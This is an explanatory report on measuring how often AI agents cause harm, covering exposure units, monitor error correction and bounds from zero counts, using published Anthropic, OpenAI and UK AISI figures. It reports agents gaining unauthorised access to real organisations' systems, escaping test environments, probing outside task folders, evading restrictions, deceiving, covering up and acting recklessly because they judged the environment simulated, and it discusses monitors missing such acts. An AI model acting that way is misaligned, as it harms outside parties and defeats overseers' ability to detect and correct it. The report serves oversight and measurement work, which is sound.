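# Estimating How Often AI Agents Cause Harm, and How Badly, Across Millions of Low-Stakes Deployments

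## What an incident rate is, and what to divide by

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. An agent can send an email itself, while a chatbot drafts one for a person to send. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses roughly this one, partly because an analyst can apply it to records of which tools a system used.

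An agent's session is one continuous piece of work for a user. It usually includes many tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The session's transcript is the stored record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. Most sessions involve small tasks, such as correcting a line of code or moving a meeting, and when one goes wrong, the harm is usually too slight for anyone to write down. But companies now run millions of these sessions, so slight harms add up and unlikely ones happen. To estimate the total harm, researchers borrow methods for counting rare events in large populations, mainly from epidemiologists and insurers, who have long used them.

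An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or clearly went against what its user or operator (the business that deploys the agent) intended. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, through luck or because something stopped it. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure.

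*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) points out that incident reports can identify harmful events but cannot give rates or valid comparisons until someone defines the population at risk. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that are combined in a raw count: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much the systems are used, and how often each use causes harm.

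In the main example from Mengesha and colleagues, the count and the rate move in opposite directions. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm when American users came to them for support. Using user numbers and percentages published by OpenAI, they estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them. Bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The inputs are rough, since the estimate extends one company's figures to the whole industry, and a simulation of the uncertainty gave a probability of only 59% that exposure had risen while harm per use had fallen. Still, a reader would need both figures, because the count alone makes chatbots look increasingly dangerous and the rate alone leaves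 out the 1.6 million additional bad responses.

Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, in money or on a graded scale. Total harm is then a product, which the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body for insurance mathematicians, writes as

exposure units × frequency × severity = expected losses

where frequency is the expected number of losses per unit of exposure (the incident rate) and severity is the expected cost of each loss. The formula explains why a fleet of agents that does only trivial damage can still be expensive, and why halving the rate is no comfort if the average incident becomes three times as costly.

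### An invented fleet of ten million sessions

Suppose a fleet of agents runs 10 million sessions a month, and 1 session in 10,000 has an incident. That makes 1,000 incidents a month. Suppose also that 999 of them cost $20 each and one costs $500,000. The month's losses are $519,980, or about $520 per incident and 5 cents per session. But the typical incident costs $20, and a single incident accounts for 96% of the losses.

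The rare, largest losses are the tail of the distribution, and the tail is heavy when they make up much of the total, as they do in this invented month. Frequency times severity still gives the right answer if the average severity is right, but a heavy tail makes that average hard to estimate. An analyst who drew 100 of the 1,000 incidents at random would have a 90% chance of missing the expensive one, and in that case would estimate the month's losses at $20,000.

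Scale also changes what "rare" means. Let *p* be the chance that a given failure occurs in one session and *n* the number of sessions. If sessions fail independently of one another, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

where the approximation holds for small *p*. Take a failure with a chance of 1 in 10 million per session. Over a month of the invented fleet's 10 million sessions, *np* equals 1 and the formula gives 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Over a year *np* equals 12 and the failure is all but certain. A developer who had run 10,000 test sessions before release would have had about 1 chance in 1,000 of ever seeing it.

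That calculation assumes that sessions fail independently, but sessions in one fleet share a model, and often the same tools and software updates. Suppose the failure still occurs once per 10 million sessions on average, but always in bursts of 100, because a faulty update reaches many users together. The invented fleet should then expect 0.01 bursts a month. The chance of any failure in a given month drops from 63% to about 1%, but a month with a burst has 100 failures at once. The average rate is the same in both cases, so an operator can't tell from the rate alone which one to prepare for.

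### What to count

Not everyone would agree on the 1,000 assumed so far, because it depends on several decisions that the people who keep incident records have made differently.

An incident rate can count only events that did harm, or it can count every event in which an agent departed from what people intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody wanted, such as exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, so a count of harms would include almost none of them, though all were departures from intent. Somebody who has to pay for damage wants the count of harms. An engineer may prefer to count departures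 because they are more common and appear sooner, but they are useful as a warning only if they share causes with the serious harms, which needs separate evidence. Departures are also harder to judge, because users seldom spell out everything they intend.

Definitions of an incident also differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes both alleged harms and near harms. The European Union's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. If the invented fleet had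 4,000 near misses a month in addition to its 1,000 incidents, counting them would raise its rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. The combined rate would also hide some improvements, because it would stay the same when a better approval step turned incidents into near misses.

An agent with a faulty instruction can make the same mistake in hundreds of sessions, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether that counts as one incident or hundreds. The AI Incident Database files such repeats under the original incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a "variant" as an event that has the same causes as a known incident, involves the same systems and produces similar harms. Editors group variants because each new entry takes time, and a system that misfires constantly would generate more entries than they could handle.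 *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, uses the registry record as its unit, rather than the article, the victim or the download.

Such units work well for a library of failures, where a reader wants to know what kinds of thing go wrong, but badly for a rate. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their self-harm question, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. Their software estimated that these contained between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, nearly all in two entries that summarised many cases. A rate's numerator has to be in the same unit as its denominator. If the denominator is sessions, the numerator should be sessions that contained an incident, so a session in which the agent wrongly deleted three files counts once.

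The last decision is how to measure severity. American aviation has long used two grades. An event is an "accident" if it involved injury, death or enough damage, and operators must always report it. Anything less is an "incident", which operators report voluntarily unless an authority compels them to, as McGregor and colleagues explain. Grades are quick to assign and work for harms that nobody can price. But they can't be multiplied, because grade 4 doesn't mean twice as bad as grade 2. The actuaries' formula therefore requires severity in units that can be added, such as dollars or hours of lost work.

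The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has answered some of these questions in Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An **AI incident** is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

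- injury to people or harm to their health;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A **serious AI incident** involves a more severe form of the harms on the same list: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An **AI disaster** is more severe than a serious incident. It disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An **AI hazard** is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, including a near miss. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies the definitions of incidents and hazards to a running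 collection of news stories.

Agent mishaps fit this scheme fairly well. An agent that overwrites a customer's records has harmed property, a category in which Perset and Aranda also include financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. If the agent only came close to overwriting them, the event is a hazard. An agent that only opens a file it shouldn't have opened has caused a hazard at most, unless it broke a privacy law. Two features of the definitions make counting difficult, however. First, an incident has no minimum size, so $20 of wasted spending qualifies, while each jurisdiction decides when harm becomes "serious". Second, the phrase "series of events" was included deliberately so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. A regulator may well want that, but it means a statistician could report 1,000 small losses from one cause as either 1,000 incidents or a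 single serious one.

### What to divide by

Insurers also have to choose a denominator when they set prices. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook *Ratemaking* (2001), a unit of exposure should relate directly to the potential for loss, be practical to determine, and respond to changes in the exposure to loss. These requirements conflict. For insurance against faulty products, the best unit might be the number of products currently in use, but that is generally impossible to count. The same difficulty arises with agents, for which there are at least six candidate units.

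**Tool calls** are the unit closest to the harm, because agents act on the world through them, and they are easy to log. But the rate per call falls when an agent starts splitting its work into smaller steps, even if it ruins just as many jobs. The rate also misses harms that come from a combination of calls. For example, reading a password file and sending a message may each be legitimate, but doing one after the other can cause harm.

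**Sessions** match what a user would call a piece of work, but a rate per session doesn't account for how long that work is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. If agents take on longer jobs each year, the rate per session can rise even as every step becomes safer.

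**Hours**, a familiar denominator for factory accident rates, can be misleading for agents. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes one company's use of a coding agent to repair its databases, over 27 sessions, about 3,000 tool calls and about 410 hours. The hours are counted from the first event in each session to the last, and people left sessions open across working days, so the total includes long stretches in which nothing happened. One mishap in that work would be a rate of 1 per 27 sessions, 1 per 3,000 tool calls or 1 per 410 hours, and the hourly rate is the least meaningful of the three. Even true working time misleads when agents work at different speeds. Anthropic offers a mode in which its Opus 4.6 model produces output 2.5 times as fast, and an agent that did the same work at that pace with the same mistakes would have 2.5 times as many incidents per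 hour.

**Tokens**, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a convenient denominator because providers bill by them, but they measure wordiness. In Anthropic's coding study, a novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. That is about 120 words per action for novices and 270 for experts, so if both groups had the same incident rate per action, the novices' rate per word would be more than twice as high.

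**Users** are the right denominator for estimating how many people suffer an incident, but a poor one for measuring how reliable the agent is. A per-user rate averages over people who differ enormously in how much they use the agent and how closely they supervise it. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

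Jiang and Colditz divide by **tasks**. They follow agents the way medical researchers follow patients, but measure an agent's working life in completed tasks rather than elapsed time because, as noted above, models work at different speeds. In one of their experiments, 200 agents built on nine models each worked through the same 18 tasks in a test environment. They looked for "probing", which they defined as listing or opening something outside the task folder, searching the system, or trying an action that the environment blocked. Probing occurred in 641 of the 3,600 tasks (18%). The rate per agent was twice as high, with 72 of the 200 agents (36%) probing at least once.

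Comparing those percentages shows that the behaviour clustered heavily in some agents, which neither percentage would have revealed on its own. If every task had carried the same independent 18% chance of probing, then by the at-least-one formula 97% of the agents would have probed in at least one of their 18 tasks. Only 36% did, and those agents probed in about half their tasks on average. The weakness of tasks as a unit is that they need a boundary. An experimenter can assign 18 separate tasks, but in ordinary use people change their minds halfway through and ask for three things at once, so somebody has to decide where one task stops.

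For most purposes sessions are a reasonable compromise, since a provider can count them in its own products and a user can say whether one went wrong. Publishing the number of tool calls alongside them helps readers see when sessions are getting longer. Counting only the sessions in which the harm was possible also helps. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and propose specifying it with a fixed form of question: among a given set of subjects that meet a given opportunity, how many risk events occur per period? Suppose only 2 million of the invented fleet's 10 million monthly sessions allow the agent to delete files, and 200 of its 1,000 monthly incidents are unwanted deletions. The deletion rate is 1 in 50,000 across all sessions and 1 in 10,000 across the sessions where a deletion could have happened. An operator about to give every agent permission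 to delete files needs the second figure.

### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy gives the best public picture of what agents are exposed to, and the choice of denominator shaped it throughout. The study drew on Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the company could follow whole sessions, though almost entirely in software work. The API, through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude, covers thousands of customers and many more kinds of use. But API requests arrive one by one, and Anthropic has limited visibility into the systems its customers build around them, so it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session.

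For the API, therefore, Anthropic fell back on the tool call. It drew 998,481 calls at random and had Claude classify each one from its context, which included the instructions the agent had received and the conversation up to that point. Privacy rules kept people from inspecting the underlying data, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. The main results were these:

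- 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer;
- 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval;
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way;
- software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent.

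With a sample this large, chance error is negligible, about 0.02 percentage points either way on the 0.8%, but the labels and the sampling are less certain. Manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But customers may also review an agent's work at a later stage, which the API data would not show. Long jobs, such as repeated edits to code, count for more in the sample than short ones because they involve more calls. Some of the calls were probably tests. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

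None of the percentages is an incident rate. An irreversible action is usually an email that somebody wanted to send. The 0.8% measures exposure to mistakes that can't be undone.

If each of the invented fleet's 10 million monthly sessions made 20 tool calls, the fleet would make 200 million calls a month, and 0.8% of them, or 1.6 million, would be irreversible actions. The figure of 20 is also invented and is probably low for coding work, where four turns of about 10 actions each would bring it closer to 40 and the monthly total of irreversible actions to 3.2 million.

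Because Anthropic can't join calls into sessions, it can't tell how those 1.6 million irreversible actions are distributed. They could be spread across 1.6 million sessions, one in each, or concentrated in 80,000 sessions in which all 20 calls are irreversible. An operator might add a confirmation prompt everywhere in the first case and closely supervise a few customers in the second. Similarly, one call in five came from an agent with no visible safeguard, but that figure doesn't show how many of the irreversible actions were unguarded. It is consistent with all of them or none.

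### Low stakes on average

Anthropic's data support describing most agent work as "low-stakes". Claude also scored the calls for risk from 1 (a mistake has no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could cause substantial harm), and the vast majority scored near the low end. Anthropic grouped similar calls together, and its examples of high-risk groups included planting hidden code to steal access keys (average score 6.0), retrieving patients' medical records (4.4), and putting bug fixes into live web applications (3.6).

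But the description applies to the work as a whole, and an agent acts one call at a time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats the stakes of an action and its reversibility as separate properties. It lists scheduling as low-stakes work, but a scheduling agent sends communications all day, which the paper lists as an irreversible action, along with making payments and deleting or overwriting data. Routine coding also gives an agent access to data it can destroy, as when a coding agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS.

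Averages hide this, and Anthropic warns that its own reassuring headline figures "can obscure deployments at the frontier". Its system drops any group of calls that too few customers make, so the most unusual uses never appear in the results. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at around 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

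The solution is to calculate a separate rate for dangerous actions, dividing the incidents they cause by the number of such actions. If the invented fleet's 1,000 incidents were spread evenly over its 200 million calls, 8 would fall among the 1.6 million irreversible ones. If an operator instead found 100 of the 1,000 there, the incident rate would be 1 in 16,000 for irreversible calls and about 1 in 220,000 for all others. The overall rate would be 1 in 200,000 in both cases.

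## Measuring the rate from a provider's own logs

A company that runs agents usually stores their transcripts, so it can look for incidents itself instead of waiting for someone to complain. But there are too many transcripts for people to read them all. If each took five minutes, the invented fleet's 10 million monthly sessions would take more than 830,000 hours to read, a month of full-time work for about 5,000 people. Providers therefore have software read the transcripts first, and people read the few it picks out. This software is usually called a monitor, and it is often a language model itself.

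A measurement of this kind has six steps:

1. Choose the transcripts, either all of them or a random sample, and record which ones the collection leaves out.
2. Screen them cheaply. A search for certain words or addresses can set most of them aside, and a model can then read the rest and flag the suspicious ones.
3. Have people review the flagged sessions and count the incidents they confirm. If there are too many flags, a random sample of them will do.
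4. Have people review a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag, to look for incidents it missed.
5. Correct the count for the monitor's errors.
6. Report the rate separately for each model version and type of use, with the number of sessions behind each figure.

Sampling in the first step saves money and still gives a fair estimate of how often a common failure happens, but it works badly for a failure that happened only once. If an operator reviews 1% of sessions, a one-off incident has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, however good the monitor is. Anthropic's own testing had this gap until the summer of 2026. The company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

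### Correcting for the monitor's errors

A monitor can miss a real incident, and it can flag a harmless session. Four quantities describe the outcome:

- *p* is the true share of sessions that contain an incident, which is what the analyst wants to know;
- *q* is the share of sessions that the monitor flags;
- *Se*, the sensitivity, is the share of real incidents that the monitor catches;
- *Sp*, the specificity, is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor correctly leaves alone, so 1 − *Sp* is its false-alarm rate.

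The flags are a mixture of real catches and false alarms:

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms from the flags, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for missed incidents.

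Suppose the invented fleet's monitor catches 80% of incidents and raises a false alarm in 0.05% of harmless sessions. In a month with 1,000 incidents, it flags 800 of them and about 5,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless sessions, for a total of about 5,800. Putting *q* = 0.058% into the formula gives 1 in 10,000, which is the original 1,000 incidents.

That works only because the example assumes a precisely known false-alarm rate. If the rate is really 0.055%, the estimate from the same 5,800 flags falls to about 375 incidents. At 0.058% it falls to zero, and at 0.045% it rises to about 1,600. These small differences matter because incidents are so rare that false alarms outnumber real catches by six to one. A 10% error in the number of false alarms is about 500 sessions, more than half the number of incidents the monitor caught. A 10% error in sensitivity matters much less. If the monitor catches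 72% of incidents instead of 80%, the estimate rises from 1,000 to about 1,110. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.005 percentage points, an operator would need nearly 800,000 transcripts that people had confirmed as harmless.

Reviewing the flags takes much less time. At five minutes each, 5,800 flagged sessions take about 480 hours, or a month's work for three people. The reviewers confirm 800 incidents and discard the false alarms, so the estimate no longer depends on the false-alarm rate. Dividing 800 by the sensitivity of 80% gives a total of 1,000 incidents. Even reviewing a random tenth of the flags would be useful, since 580 reviews should turn up about 80 real incidents and put the monthly total between roughly 800 and 1,200.

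Reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the invented fleet's reviewers wrongly dismissed one real incident in ten, they would confirm 720 incidents and estimate 900.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because a monitor can catch one kind of failure well and miss nearly all of another. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports running its monitors over the transcripts of three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged about half of the agent's actions during the attack in one incident. In another it flagged about 1%, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have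 missed that incident altogether. A second monitor, which checks actions before they run, would have blocked 66%, 55% and 7% of the actions in the three incidents. These are shares of actions rather than of incidents, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they make a single value of *Se* for all failures implausible.

Suppose 900 of the invented fleet's 1,000 incidents are of a familiar kind that the monitor catches 85% of the time, and 100 are of an unfamiliar kind that it catches 35% of the time. The monitor catches 765 of the first kind and 35 of the second, or 80% overall. If the mix shifts to 500 of each, it catches only 600, and an analyst who still divides by 80% reports 750 incidents. The published rate falls by a quarter even though the fleet still has 1,000 incidents.

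### What a random check can rule out

An operator can look for missed incidents by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 of them and find nothing wrong.

If a share *r* of the unflagged sessions contained incidents, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* independent sessions would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So if the sample contains no incidents, the upper 95% bound on *r* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

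For 30,000 sessions the bound is 1 in 10,000. The invented fleet has about 9,994,000 unflagged sessions a month, so even though the sample contained no incidents, the monitor could have missed up to about 1,000, as many as the fleet's true total. It actually missed 200, and a sample of this size had a 55% chance of containing none of them. Having confirmed 800 incidents, the operator can say only that the total is probably between 800 and 1,800, and that the monitor probably catches at least 44% of them.

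Larger samples make the estimate more precise, but only gradually. Reviewers would have to read half of the month's sessions to find about 100 of the 200 missed incidents, which would be enough to estimate the number missed to within about 15%.

A better approach is to read more of the sessions in which a miss is likely. Many monitors give each session a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose the invented fleet's reviewers draw 20,000 sessions from the 100,000 that scored just below the threshold, and find 30 incidents. Because they read one session in five, they multiply by five and estimate 150 missed incidents in that group. The other 10,000 reviews go to the remaining 9.9 million sessions. If those reviews find nothing, the upper bound from the rule of three is still nearly 3,000 incidents. The operator learns more about failures that scored just below the threshold, but knows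 less than before about failures with lower scores.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI has published for the coding agents its own staff use. A monitor built on one of OpenAI's models reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigns it a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, in which a model would covertly pursue its own aims.

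If "tens of millions" of transcripts means 30 million, about 1 transcript in 30,000 produced a moderate alert. The incident rate could be lower, because many of the alerts came from deliberate red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour, and some of the others may have been false alarms. It could also be higher, because the monitor may have missed cases.

For the highest level, the rule of three needs an adjustment. If a share *p* of transcripts contains such an incident and the monitor catches a share *Se* of them, the monitor will detect one in a share *p* × *Se* of transcripts. After no detections in *n* transcripts, the upper 95% bound on *p* is therefore

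3 / (*n* × *Se*)

With *n* assumed to be 30 million, the bound depends on sensitivity as follows:

| Assumed sensitivity | Upper bound on the rate | Most incidents to expect per month in the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 80% | 1 in 8 million | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 2 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in real use, so nobody knows which row applies. The lower rows should be taken seriously because there were no real cases at the highest level to test the monitor on, and a scheming agent would presumably try to look like an ordinary one. Staged cases can help, and OpenAI has tested the monitor on agents that attempt to sabotage code. The monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI notes that this test is easier in several respects than monitoring real work.

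The monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal traffic, mainly in custom or local setups. Again assuming 30 million monitored transcripts, up to about 30,000 more were unmonitored. These could hardly change the average rate, but the bound doesn't apply to them, and unusual setups could plausibly fail in unusual ways. The bound also doesn't apply to OpenAI's customers, who give agents different work and permissions.

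### The rates in Anthropic's system card

AI companies publish a system card, a long technical document about a model's abilities and risks, when they release a major model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with a limited release, contains several rates from internal use and from training:

| Behaviour | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | under 0.01% | completions |
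| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | under 0.01% | completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | under 0.0002% | completions |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | under 0.0002% | completions |
| Clear cover-ups | under 1 in 1 million | Claude Code transcripts |
| Trying to get past network restrictions | about 0.05% | training episodes |
| Succeeding in getting past them | about 0.01% | training episodes |

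A completion is a single output from the model, and one session can contain many. If each session in the invented fleet had 20 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean 20,000 bad completions a month. They would affect at most 1 session in 500, and fewer if some sessions contained several. Neither a rate per completion nor a rate per tool call shows how many sessions were affected.

The figures for completions and transcripts are also upper limits only on what the monitoring detected, so the true rates could be higher. If the monitoring caught only half of the attempts to get around restrictions, the true rate could be close to 0.02%.

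Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. It found no clear case of dishonesty or a cover-up with the final version. The strength of this evidence depends on how many transcripts the final version had produced by then. If there had been 500,000, a count of zero would still allow a rate of 6 in a million, well above the ceiling of 1 in a million that Anthropic published for cover-ups. Anthropic also changed the training several times with these behaviours in mind, which supports the claim of improvement.

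The card also gives a good reason to measure rates from logs. Anthropic tested an early version of the model for 24 hours before allowing staff to use it as an agent. The most concerning behaviours emerged only after the test, during monitored internal use. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that many of the worst behaviours are rare, so it takes a large number of transcripts to see one.

In about 0.025% of training episodes for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic found reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model had justified on the grounds that its environment was simulated, as it was in training. These cases were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer or a website. In certain families of those tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. For the newer Mythos 5.1, the rate in such tasks was 0.022% late in training.

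### Separate rates for versions and uses

Differences between model versions can be large. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, against 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Newer models aren't always safer, however. In simulations of a similar kind, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) records more unsanctioned attacks from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than from its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

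These percentages don't belong in an estimate for ordinary sessions, because Anthropic's automated tester actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, and the company says it doesn't know how often the same conditions occur in real use. The comparison between versions is more informative, though Anthropic is wary of reading too much into the exact order.

A bad version can go unnoticed in a pooled rate until most users have it. Suppose the invented fleet runs a new version in 5% of its sessions, and that version has incidents in 1 session in 2,000, five times the old rate. The new version causes 250 incidents a month and the old one 950. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, which an operator might mistake for normal monthly variation. If the operator then moves all sessions to the new version, the total rises to 5,000.

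Splitting the rate by type of use helps for the same reason, since an agent may handle calendars well and databases badly. But if an operator splits the data too finely, the rates become unreliable. Dividing the invented fleet's 1,000 incidents among five versions and 20 types of use leaves an average of 10 in each of 100 groups, and a group that would typically have 10 could easily have 5 or 16 by chance. Publishing the counts along with the rates lets readers judge which differences are worth attention.

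Those margins are too narrow if incidents come in bursts. If the invented fleet's 1,000 monthly incidents were independent, the total would fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of months. If they came in an average of 100 bursts of 10, the range would be about 800 to 1,200. An operator who overlooked the bursts would start looking for a deterioration after a month with 1,150 incidents, even though chance alone could explain the increase.

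The remedy is to treat each burst of incidents as one observation. An analyst can group incidents by customer, update or instruction, then calculate the margin of error by repeatedly redrawing whole groups at random rather than single sessions. Publishing both the number of affected sessions and the number of distinct causes also helps.

### Anthropic's searches of July to September 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs (single attempts at a test, each with its own transcript) in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the day after the search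 began, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the access.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. The incidents involved six runs, or 1 in 23,500, because four runs of one test attacked the same company. Treating the six runs as independent would overstate the certainty of the estimate. Treating the three incidents as independent events gives a wide 95% range for the rate, from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

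The search also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of reading everything in order, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found another set of runs with internet access. It contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

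Correcting for monitor error would not have revealed the fourth incident, because the formula applies only to transcripts the monitor has read. The monitor's sensitivity is zero for transcripts missing from the collection. An operator can check for missing transcripts by comparing the collection with a separate record of which agents ran, such as billing data or network logs.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that runs its cybersecurity tests, many unrelated evaluations, training environments, and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

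The incident rate depends heavily on which of these totals goes into the denominator:

| Transcripts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs in the first search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million in the wide search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first and last rates differ about 2,500-fold, although three of the incidents are the same. The last rate is lower because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which the agent had no way to reach a stranger's computer, so an incident of this kind could hardly have happened. The drop does not mean Claude had become 2,500 times safer. Even the middle row overstates exposure, since a web address can appear in a transcript without the agent being online.

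The rate was far higher when every run was exposed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of them (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

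Per run, the rate of 9 in 43 is about 5,000 times the 6 in 141,006 from Anthropic's first search. Exposure probably explains part of that gap too, because Anthropic had selected runs in which Claude *could* have reached the internet, and many of them may have had no open connection. Anthropic's archive also covers several models rather than one, and its six runs all involved breaking into somebody's systems, whereas the institute's nine include any harmful action beyond the test's scope. In both sets of tests, the model had instructions to hack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so neither figure is a suitable estimate for a fleet that manages calendars and fixes code.

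The wide search may also have missed some incidents. It found all four known ones, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would find others. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, and it would have about an 8% chance of missing all of another four. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so they were not a blind test.

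Anthropic's first scan did, however, have a sensible design. It looked for traces of a step that every such incident requires, since an agent can't break into an outside system without contacting it, and the contact will usually leave an address in the transcript. The scan discarded 98% of the transcripts, and a random check of the discards would have been nearly useless. To show that they contained fewer than 10 incidents, reviewers would have had to read about 140 million of them and find nothing. When a screen looks for a necessary condition, an operator can defend its sensitivity by argument, even where sampling could never establish it.

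The wide search also had a severity threshold, so the rate of 4 in 481 million counts only incidents at least as serious as the break-ins. It excludes milder cases such as the unintended actions Anthropic described in October, which the company judged significantly less severe.

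## What public incident databases can and cannot show

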